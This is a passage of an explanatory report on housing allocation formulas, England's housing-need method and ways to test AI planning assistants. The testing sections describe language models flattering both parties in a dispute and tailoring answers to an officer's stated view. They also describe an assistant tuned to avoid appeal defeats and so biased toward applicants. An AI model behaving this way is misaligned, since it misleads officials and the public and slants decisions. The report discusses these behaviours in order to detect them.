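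Designers often skip this choice. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) found that systems built to predict harm tended to conflate prediction with allocation, putting the people with the highest predicted risk first in line for help. Predictions of risk are factual, so even accurate ones cannot justify the moral position that the person at highest risk should get the home.

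Amanda Kube, Sanmay Das and Patrick Fowler estimated what ranking by benefit might achieve in *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes* (2019). They trained a model on records of families in the homeless system of a large American metropolitan area to predict each household's chance of returning to homelessness under each type of service, such as emergency shelter or rapid re-housing. A second program then reassigned the households among the same number of places to minimize the expected number of returns. The new assignments would have reduced repeat homelessness substantially, but a significant fraction of households would have had a higher predicted chance of returning than under the services they actually got.

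Those figures depend on the model correctly predicting how each household would have fared with services it never received. Caseworkers may have given some families shelter and others longer help for reasons the database doesn't record, and the model could mistake the influence of those reasons for an effect of the service. The figures also depend on how success is defined. If it means not returning to homeless services, a person who moves to another state or dies may count as a success.

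People who would house the most vulnerable first argue that society owes the most to whoever is in the most danger, and that ranking by benefit could abandon the same people year after year because they are hard to help. Defenders of ranking by benefit reply that each wasted place leaves someone else on the street, and that the people who are hardest to help may need a different service rather than higher priority. The USC Center for AI in Society partly agrees with this last point, noting that some people with high scores may do well with lighter support and some with low scores may need supportive housing.

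### Equal shares and equal results

A city that ranks people for scarce homes may also want to treat racial or other groups fairly. It could aim to house the same share of each group, or to have the same share of each group end up with a stable home. Jo and colleagues proved that it usually cannot do both.

In a fictional example, groups X and Y each have 100 members, and the agency has 100 homes. Without help, 50% of X and 40% of Y would be stably housed in two years. A home from the agency raises a member's chance of stable housing by 30 percentage points in X and 20 in Y.

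| Rule | Homes for X | Homes for Y | X stable | Y stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same share of homes | 50 | 50 | 65 | 50 | 115 |
| Same results | 20 | 80 | 56 | 56 | 112 |
| Most vulnerable first | 0 | 100 | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Greatest benefit first | 100 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 120 |

In the first row, for instance, X has 50 people who would be stable anyway plus 50 × 0.3 = 15 more. Each rule produces a different result, and the most efficient one gives no homes at all to the group that is worse off. (Real groups overlap, so a real ranking would rarely be so extreme.)

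Equal shares and equal results can coincide only if

(Y's gain − X's gain) × share housed = X's success without help − Y's success without help

Here the left side is (20 − 30) × 0.5 = −5 and the right side is 10. For the two goals to agree, a home would have to help members of Y by 50 points instead of 20. A housing agency cannot raise the gain to that level by changing its formula, because the gain depends on health, family, landlords and the job market.

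Better measurement does not remove the conflict. In the example, the agency knows everyone's risk exactly, but housing people by risk still leaves the groups ten points apart. Jo and colleagues prove more generally that policies based on a vulnerability score will usually lead to unequal outcomes, even if the score is perfectly accurate. A 2018 report had already found a similar pattern in Los Angeles, where the system matched Black and white people to housing at similar rates, but more Black people became homeless again.

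An agency can narrow the gap in results by adding information about how much each person would benefit, but it then stops putting the most vulnerable first. It could narrow the gap further by also using group membership, which would give the 20 and 80 homes in the second row. American fair housing law would generally forbid considering group membership if the groups are racial.

Even "equal results" has several meanings. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022), a study of the same kind of homelessness records, shows that equalising each group's improvement conflicts with equalising its shortfall from its best possible result. In the example, giving 40 homes to X and 60 to Y would improve each group's result by 12 people compared with no help. Giving 60 to X and 40 to Y would leave each group 12 people short of its best possible result, so either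 allocation could truthfully be described as equal.

### England's standard method

English councils must work out how many homes their area needs before they choose sites. Since 2018, national policy has expected them to use a formula called the standard method. Before then, each council commissioned its own assessment, and consultants for developers and residents argued over it at public hearings.

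The calculation has two steps, set out in the UK government's *Housing and economic needs assessment*. The baseline is 0.8% of the homes that already exist in the area. The council then compares house prices with the earnings of people who work there, using medians averaged over five years. If homes cost more than five times earnings, it increases the baseline:

adjustment = 1 + 0.95 × (price-to-earnings ratio − 5) / 5

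A district with 100,000 homes has a baseline of 800 new homes a year. If a typical home there costs nine times typical earnings, the adjustment is 1 + 0.95 × 4/5 = 1.76, so the district needs 1,408 homes a year. A district of the same size where a typical home costs five times typical earnings would need 800.

Housing targets rise quickly in expensive areas. The Ground Level (2026) gives the example of Cotswold, a rural district with 46,213 homes and a ratio of 14.56. The adjustment of 2.82 produces a target of about 1,040 homes a year, more than 2% of the existing stock.

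The government's guidance calls the result the minimum number of homes an area needs, but it depends on a multiplier of 0.95 that ministers chose and that can't be worked out by counting households. With a multiplier of 0.25, the formula would give the district with 100,000 homes a figure of 960 a year. Ministers raised the multiplier in December 2024 to direct more homes to places where prices are furthest from local incomes, according to the UK government's *Building the homes we need*. The figures for all districts add up to about 370,000 homes a year. This is well above the 300,000 a year that would meet the government's goal of 1.5 million homes in this Parliament, because some of the planned homes will not get built.

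The choice of baseline also benefits some people and disadvantages others. The earlier formula started from projections of how many new households would form. Those projections extend past trends, so a town that had built little, and whose young adults had moved away or stayed with their parents, could appear to need few homes. Starting from 0.8% of the existing stock reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a town that refused homes for decades has a smaller stock. The price adjustment is how the formula accounts for households still waiting for a home. According to the guidance, people may want to live near work in an area where they can't find a home they can afford.

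To turn the need figure into a target, a council considers its land, flood risk and protected countryside. It may plan for fewer homes if it can justify that to an inspector. Under the rules published this August, a council must write an action plan if builders complete less than 95% of the required homes, and must identify 20% more land if they complete less than 85%, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Better late than never* (2026).

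The new national framework of August 2026 kept a revised version of the method. The draft had proposed a cap of four times the baseline, and Rapleys' *NPPF Policy Comparison* (2026) describes the final version as broadly what the government had consulted on. With the multiplier at 0.95, a cap at that level would apply only where homes cost more than about 21 times earnings, so it would not affect either district above.

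### The "mutant algorithm"

In August 2020 a Conservative government proposed a formula much like today's. It started from 0.5% of the existing stock or projected household growth, whichever was higher, then added one increase for high prices and another for prices that had risen over ten years. It also removed the cap that had protected expensive areas from steep increases.

That same month, a formula for grading pupils who could not sit their exams caused a national row, and Boris Johnson, then prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm". *Mangling the mutant* (Spry and Haynes, 2020) recounts how opponents of the housing formula borrowed the phrase.

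The successive formulas give very different targets for the district with 100,000 homes. The table assumes that the number of households would grow by 400 a year and that the price ratio rose from 7 to 9 in ten years.

| Formula | Calculation | Homes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 400 × 1.3125 | 525 |
| August 2020 proposal | 500 × 1.8125 | 906 |
| December 2020, for one of the 20 largest cities and towns | 525 × 1.35 | 709 |
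| December 2020, elsewhere | 525 | 525 |
| Since December 2024 | 800 × 1.76 | 1,408 |

Under the proposal, expensive areas in the south and east would have had to plan for more homes, and many places in the north for fewer. Lib Dem Voice's *2020*, a review on a Liberal Democrat website, called the formula crude and said it undercut the government's own plans for northern growth. Existing owners in a Surrey village might see a higher target as a loss, but a family hoping to move there would not.

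MHCLG (2020) replied that the figures were "not targets" but a guide, and that councils would still take account of protected land. This was technically correct but did little to settle the objections. *MHCLG drops plans for new algorithm method to calculate housing need* (Dunton, 2021) reports that many of the objectors were Conservative MPs and councillors from the areas with the largest increases. The government could not easily ignore members of its own party, and on 16 December it kept the 2018 formula and added 35% to the figures for the 20 largest cities and towns.

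The revised policy moved the extra homes from expensive countryside to large cities, where the governing party had fewer seats to lose. There were also respectable arguments for the change, since cities have more public transport and vacant shops. But a flat 35% increase for 20 listed places is no more neutral than the formula it replaced, and it takes less account of local prices.

In 2024 a Labour government revived the idea of counting existing homes and raised the multiplier for high prices to 0.95, from 0.25 in the formula it inherited. It also dropped the 35% increase for cities, which lowered London's figure and put more pressure on suburban and rural districts, as The Ground Level describes. The new formula has lasted two years. It was no less demanding than the earlier attempt to count existing homes, so it probably survived because of who held the seats in Parliament.

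Every eight years or so, California tells each of its regions how many homes it needs at several income levels. A regional council of local governments then divides the homes among cities by a method that must serve goals set in law, such as putting homes near jobs, and cities have to change their zoning to make room. In the cycle that began in 2013, the formula for the Los Angeles region gave Beverly Hills a target of three homes. For the current cycle, the regional council put much more weight on access to jobs and transit, and the city's target rose to about 3,100. California's targets are clearer than England's about who the homes are for, because a city cannot meet its target with expensive flats alone. Dividing the homes regionally also lets cities bargain over the method, which benefits those with enough votes on the regional council to decide it.

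### Lotteries, queues and caseworkers

Agencies long allocated homes without scoring applicants, and some people still defend the older methods. One of these, a lottery, gives everyone eligible the same chance, costs little to run and leaves applicants no reason to exaggerate. But it ignores need, so a healthy person in a friend's spare room has the same chance as someone dying under a bridge.

A lottery is much easier to defend among people whose scores don't reliably distinguish them. If the same person can score 7 one day and 8 the next, treating an 8 as more deserving than a 7 is already an undisclosed lottery. An agency could use the score to sort people into two or three broad bands and draw names within each. It could also give people in greater need more tickets. If 20 people in the top band get three tickets each and 80 others get one each, a person in the top band has about a 2.1%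 chance (3 in 140) of getting the first home, and each of the others has about a 0.7% chance.

Lotteries also produce better evidence about the effects of housing aid than other allocation methods do. In 1997 Chicago used a lottery to set the order of more than 80,000 applicants for rent vouchers, and economists later compared people near the top of the list with people near the bottom to measure the vouchers' effects. An agency that wants to rank people by how much they would benefit needs this kind of comparison, which was not possible with the records Kube, Das and Fowler used.

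Queues reward patience and are easy to understand. English councils generally sort applicants into bands by need, then rank them within each band by waiting time. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld a scheme in the London borough of Newham that relied heavily on waiting time to rank people with a priority need, rather than comparing their needs more finely. But a queue favours people who heard about it early and have stayed in one place, and it puts someone who fled a violent partner last week at the back.

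Caseworkers can notice things that forms don't cover. *Discretionary Trees* (2023) used machine learning to study which services caseworkers gave to homeless households before services were allocated by score. Simple rules explained many of the decisions. The researchers treated the rest as discretion and found that caseworkers used it mostly for less vulnerable households. When they gave such a household more intensive help than the rules would predict, it benefited more than a randomly chosen household would have, so the caseworkers seem to have known something useful. The finding comes from one system, and the measure of benefit is a prediction. Discretion can also reflect prejudice, and applicants who lose out may never learn why.

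In *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), 13 policymakers in Los Angeles welcomed the idea of software that matches people to housing, as long as it worked alongside human decision-makers, but they did not agree on its design. A reasonable arrangement would let caseworkers move someone up the list if they give a written reason, and would have the agency check each year whether some groups receive these exceptions more often than others.

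### Why a published formula is easy to attack

Within days of the August 2020 announcement, anyone with a spreadsheet could work out the housing target for every district in England. People who disliked the targets knew they would be affected and could complain to their MP, but those who would have lived in the extra homes did not know it, so hardly anyone defended the formula on their behalf. The government dropped the formula after four months, before it had produced any homes.

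Because every VI-SPDAT assessment produced a score, reporters and researchers could compare scores by race, and the agency had to answer for the gap. Caseworkers who chose by instinct in the 1990s may have been fairer or much less fair, but they left no comparable record to check. A scoring tool can attract more criticism than a worse method because its recorded scores make its faults easier to find.

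Officials who have been through such a dispute may prefer a model that is harder to interpret. If a model learns its weights from thousands of county records, opponents have no explicit figure, such as 0.95, to object to, and the choice between prioritizing vulnerability and prioritizing benefit is hidden in the outcome that somebody chose for it to predict. This protects the agency more than the applicants, who still gain or lose by that choice and need to understand it to appeal.

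For the depot, the council could state its rule in a sentence that a tenant can follow: homes go first to households in the highest band of need, and a draw decides within each band. Councillors would vote on the bands before anyone had a score. With the rule, the council would publish how many households of each kind it expects to house and how many to leave waiting, compared with its previous rule. The English housing figures could include a similar estimate. A district told to plan for 1,408 homes a year instead of 525 would also see how many overcrowded families and adults living with their parents the extra 883 homes might house.

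## Testing the assistant and letting people challenge it

Anyone with the data can compare housing scores across groups, but a planning assistant mostly writes prose, so a council has to test it to find its faults. One way is to change a single detail of the input and compare the outputs. The table gives five such tests for the depot, with suggested numbers.

| Test | Input | Pass mark | Failure |
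|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 200 pairs of letters with the same objection but a different name, tenure or fluency | Pairs differ no more often than two runs on one letter, and the differences favour neither version | A blocked drain is a "technical issue" from an owner and a "complaint" from a renter |
| Omission | A case file with no comments from waiting households | The draft gives the effect on every listed party, or states that evidence is missing | The draft covers only people who wrote in |
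| Reversal | Requests for the best case for option C and the best case against it | Both cases use the same forecasts and give a source for each factual claim | One case cites studies and the other offers generalities |
| Stability | Five wordings of the request, each with three weights for a waiting household | Reasons and figures stay the same, and the top option changes only at the tipping points | A synonym in the request removes a reason |
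| Pressure | One question from the applicant, a neighbour, someone on the housing register and an unnamed user | Everyone gets the same facts and conclusion | The shadow is "limited" for the applicant and "severe" for the neighbour |

The council should set the pass marks before anyone sees a result. It should run the tests before buying a tool, again whenever the supplier changes the underlying model, and on a sample of live cases every few months. Xylo Core, the drafting tool in the Leeds pilot, uses models from three companies, and its supplier keeps reviewing which to use for each task, according to Leeds City Council's *Xylo Core*. A test result may therefore be a poor guide to how the software performs a few months later.

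### Same objection, different writer

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) ran a large swap test on US consumers' complaints about financial companies. Two language models rewrote each of 1,000 complaints in 36 styles that varied the writer's apparent age, education, class and location but were meant to keep the facts the same. Three AI systems then decided whether the writer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

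On average, complaints in older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but no gap in the share awarded money exceeded half a percentage point. Yet two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. Many of these differences cancelled out in the averages, so a council that compared only the average treatment of owners and renters would miss them.

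Suppose the depot test uses 200 pairs of letters about a blocked drain, and the assistant treats the two letters differently in 12 pairs. If six of those favour the owner and six the renter, the tool is erratic but shows no sign of bias. If ten favour the owner, the council should investigate, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. Tenure must be irrelevant to the objection used in the test, which rules out a letter about rising rents because it properly means something different when a tenant sends it.

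An assistant that ignored the letters would pass a swap test. Priest checked for this by also changing facts that should matter, for example by adding a documented bank error, and found that all three systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to the facts than to style. The test also needs repeat runs, because 2.8% of outcomes changed when one of the systems, GPT-4o-mini, decided identical texts again.

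Rewriting every complaint in the same plain style before the decision cut that system's education and class gaps by about 90%. In another system, the same step reversed two gaps. It did not make individual decisions detectably more stable in either system. A council that adopts such a fix should repeat the whole test with the fix in place.

Other swap tests give more reason for concern about average differences. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) covered five fields, including government benefits, and found that cues to a writer's race, gender and age consistently influenced the answers. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) examined résumé summaries and found that changing the applicant's apparent race altered the summaries written by all but one model, while changing gender made almost no difference.

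Searching an assistant's output for names can't replace a swap test, which changes only the name in the input and compares the results. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) did this with résumés, and 99.6% of the summaries left out the applicant's first name even though the models had read it.

### Missing people and missing data

The omission test starts with the council's list of affected parties. In a stricter version, testers remove all the renters' letters and have the assistant draft the report again. The new draft should omit the renters' opinions but still include the forecast of their rents.

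An officer can also plant a rare point, such as the blocked step-free path, in one letter among 200. A tool that finds 20 out of 20 planted points could still miss as many as 14% of such points, because a tool with that miss rate would find all 20 about one time in 20 (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the tool would have to find about 300 planted points without missing any.

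Some of the planted letters should mention disability. Leeds says a future version of Xylo Core will summarise public comments and will mask information about health, religion and political views before a model reads them. This protects privacy, but a letter about a wheelchair user's route could lose its mention of the wheelchair, which is what makes it important.

Incomplete databases can also cause omissions. According to the government's *Extract evaluation*, England has an estimated 190,000 to 240,000 documents on conservation areas, protected trees and Article 4 directions, and only 20–25% of them were on the national planning data platform when the evaluation was written. "No constraints found" may just mean that nobody has uploaded the document. The council can test this with a site whose tree preservation order is held only as a paper document. The draft should report that the data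 is incomplete, not that the site has no protected trees.

### Asking for both sides

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a reversal test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It gave models pairs of opposite requests, such as arguing for each US party's health policy, and a Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally detailed and engaged. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic was grading its own product alongside its rivals', the test covered US politics, and newer models have since replaced these. Still, the gap between models suggests that a council should compare suppliers.

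The reviewer should check that the cases for and against a scheme each use the relevant rows of the trade-off table, and that neither leaves out a figure because it is inconvenient. Equal length is a poor test in planning. If the evidence for a scheme is much stronger than the evidence against it, one of two 500-word cases will probably be padded.

In the pressure test, testers ask the assistant about the same case as different parties. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues gave language models accounts of moral conflicts written from either side. In 48% of cases, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. If a council's public chatbot behaved like this, the depot's developer and a neighbour could each conclude that policy supported them. The answers may properly differ in some ways, since only the applicant needs to know how to appeal, but the policies and the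 forecast shadow should be the same for both.

The user of a tool like PlanAssist is an officer, so the test should include a case in which the officer writes "I'm minded to approve this". An assistant that adjusts its answer to suit the officer's existing view will supply reasons for that view, and the officer may mistake them for independent support.

### Rewording the request

In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on 1,260 public comments about a US rule on what shops must stock if they accept food aid. Each model labelled every comment as supporting or opposing the rule and named its main argument. Each model did this with five wordings of the instructions.

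The four models correctly classified comments as supportive or opposed 92% to 97% of the time, measured on 150 comments the researchers had labelled themselves. But all four agreed on the main argument for only 1.4% of comments. For one letter from a convenience-store worker, one model labelled the main argument as the burden on small shops and another as wasted stock. When the researchers supplied a fixed list of 17 categories, full agreement rose to 30%.

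Najera and colleagues regard much of this disagreement as reasonable, because one comment often makes several points. Even so, a supplier could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy for a tool whose account of the public's arguments would be quite different if the tool ran on another model. The wording of the request mattered less than the choice of model, but GPT-5.4 still found between 196 and 288 themes depending on how the researchers phrased it.

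The weights are easier to check because the right answers follow from arithmetic. With the depot's average scores, A should come first when the weight for a waiting household is 0.75, B when it is 0.8, and C when it is 0.9. If the assistant's text favours C at all three weights, the assistant is ignoring the weight the councillors entered.

### Does the officer catch the mistakes?

The ministry says that an officer reviews PlanAssist's work, but this is a safeguard only if the officer reviews it well. People sometimes follow a system's advice despite signs that it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias, or reject advice that is right, which they call algorithm aversion.

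In the experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands. They found no sign that people deferred to an algorithm more than to a human expert. In one experiment, however, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants tested soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more careful, in which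 case that care might fade.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed earlier research and concluded that people usually misjudge when to depart from an algorithm's advice. For example, judges across the United States often override risk scores but typically make matters worse. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports a more encouraging result from a child-protection hotline whose software sometimes displayed a wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones.

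The hotline staff could compare the score with other information. Planning officers can check a draft's figures against the drawings, but they have nothing similar to check its judgments against. So they will probably catch more wrong distances than slanted conclusions.

The same study cites evidence that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance, so a council that uses an assistant to double each officer's caseload may weaken the review that is supposed to make the tool safe. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people examine a decision more thoroughly when they expect to answer for it.

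Another remedy is to have officers record a judgment before they see the draft. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this design and similar ones in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), where people used AI advice to choose lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals. Participants followed wrong advice less often when the design forced them to think for themselves than when they received the advice with an explanation. They liked the most effective designs least, so officers may resist such designs.

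PlanAssist may display its recommendation prominently. An image published with GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026) shows an application form with a green stamp reading "PlanAssist Recommended Approval - for planner review". An officer who sees that stamp first can no longer form a view without knowing the recommendation. The officer could instead write one line with a provisional decision and the main harm before opening the draft. For a house extension, this would take a minute or two.

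Writing a view down might also make the officer reluctant to change it. The council could test this by giving officers 40 past applications, with an error planted in half of the drafts. On a random half of the cases, officers would record their own view before reading the draft. The council would count both the planted errors officers missed and the correct findings they changed, since a design that reduces one could increase the other.

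### What the public gets to see

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template for UK public bodies to describe the algorithms they use, who is responsible for them and how people review their output. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires central government bodies to publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, once it reaches the pilot stage. This includes software that summarises consultation responses. The standard is only a recommendation for councils.

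That leaves a gap for tools like PlanAssist. The housing ministry pays for it but councils use it, and the duty covers tools that a body is "currently using". The register of *Algorithmic transparency records* lists the ministry, Barnet, Camden and Dorset among its organisations, but the list does not show which tools their records cover.

According to Digital Land's *A note on the technology*, the developers of Extract, the government's document reader, considered it exempt because it does not assist a decision, but they planned to add a record anyway. The exemption is debatable because if Extract misread the boundary of a conservation area, the error could affect every application inside that area.

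Worthy, Horvath and colleagues (2026) found that only four of London's 32 boroughs had voluntarily published Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) records on their use of AI. They also found that people had made 61 freedom of information requests on the subject to eight boroughs.

The Leeds record on Xylo Core shows what a good entry can offer. It names the models and states that the tool does not recommend approval or refusal. It reports accuracy of at least 85% in early tests, with a target of 99%. At 85% accuracy, a case that needs 20 suggestions would have about three wrong ones for the officer to catch. The record mentions a "comprehensive suite of bias evaluations" but gives no results. Publishing the results of the five tests would fill that gap.

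Residents can't tell from a record about a tool whether the tool drafted the report on their street. Leeds says its software logs what the software supplied and what the officer kept, and that the council could produce this log in response to an information request or a court case. A council normally has 20 working days to answer an information request, and an objector has six weeks to start a court challenge. A resident who asked on the day of the decision might have two weeks left to start a challenge after the answer arrived, so the council should publish the log with the officer's report.

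People who submit material face more explicit expectations about disclosing AI use than officers do. The Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* sets disclosure rules, and local rules may soon follow. Open Council Network's *Development Management consultation upon updated planning application validation checklist* (2026) reports that one English council approved a consultation in July on asking applicants for an AI declaration. A resident could fairly ask the officer for the same.

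### Reasons and the courts

A council that refuses permission must state its reasons clearly and precisely. It has no equivalent general duty when a committee grants permission, although an officer who grants it must keep a written record with reasons. In a 2017 case about Dover, the Supreme Court held that fairness can require a committee to give reasons, for example when it approves a controversial scheme against its officers' advice. Reasons must deal with the main points in dispute. If the step-free path was one of them, a fluent draft that never mentions it could be inadequate.

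Courts will also overturn a permission if an officer's report seriously misled the committee on a point that mattered. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court quashes planning permission for 132-flat scheme over misleading officers’ report* covers one such case, with no suggestion that AI was involved. The test concerns what councillors were led to believe, so it should apply equally to a report drafted by software.

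The closest English precedent on relying on someone else's draft seems to involve a human assistant. A planning inspector sent an appeal planning officer to visit a site where the applicant wanted an illuminated advertisement. The officer recommended dismissing the appeal, and the inspector, who had not visited the site, agreed in a single sentence (Local Government Lawyer, *PINS appeals planning officer scheme found procedurally unfair*). The High Court ruled the process unfair, partly because the officer had gone beyond reporting facts (Estates Gazette). The Court of Appeal then reversed that ruling (Local Government Lawyer, *Court of Appeal overturns judgment on use of appeal planning officers*).

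A council could cite the case to defend an officer who adopts an AI draft after reading the evidence. An objector could reply that the assistant in that case was a person who had visited the site and discussed it with the inspector. Neither argument is certain to succeed.

Courts have dealt more directly with errors that parties make when using AI. In *Ayinde* (2025), which arose from a homelessness claim against the London borough of Haringey, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. The High Court warned lawyers that they must check anything AI produces.

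### Errors that nobody appeals

The High Court judgment *Wadhurst Parish Council v SSHCLG* (Mould, 2025) sets out a typical sequence. A council refused two applications at Bewl Water, a reservoir on the border of Kent and East Sussex. The applicant appealed, and an inspector reconsidered the merits and granted both applications. The parish council could then only ask the court whether the inspector's decision was valid.

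In the depot case, a renter who thought the council had underestimated the harm of C would likewise need to point to a legal error, get a court's permission to proceed and pay for lawyers. Households on the housing register could not appeal against a refusal. They can ask for a review of some decisions about their own applications, but not of a planning decision that removes 260 homes they might have applied for.

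The difference could gradually bias the assistant. Suppose its drafts lead to 100 serious errors against each of three groups, namely applicants, neighbours and waiting households. If 20 applicants win appeals and one neighbour wins in court, 20 of the 21 errors exposed will be errors against applicants. A supplier that adjusted the assistant to avoid defeats would make it more lenient towards applicants, even though it had made just as many serious errors against each of the other groups.

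Developers sometimes protect waiting households by pursuing their own interests. A developer appealing against the refusal of C would argue that the town needs homes, probably better than any household could. But the developer has no reason to complain if a report overstates how many households could afford the flats, or overlooks the need for larger ones.

Giving objectors a right of appeal would help neighbours more than people who never heard of the scheme. Ireland has such a right, generally for people who commented on the application. For example, *Inspector's Report ABP-315974-23* (Caprani) concerns a third party's appeal against permission to extend a house in County Cavan. Supporters can say that whichever side loses should be able to get an independent review. Opponents can answer that these appeals would delay homes and give another chance to the people who already dominate consultations.

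A council can look for errors itself in decisions that nobody challenged. Each year it could draw a random sample of these decisions, both approvals and refusals, and pay a reviewer from outside the planning team to check how each report treated the parties who sent nothing in. The review would come too late to change those decisions, but the council could correct the assistant and publish the errors by group. It should require the supplier to test any change to the assistant on those cases as well as on the ones that applicants won.
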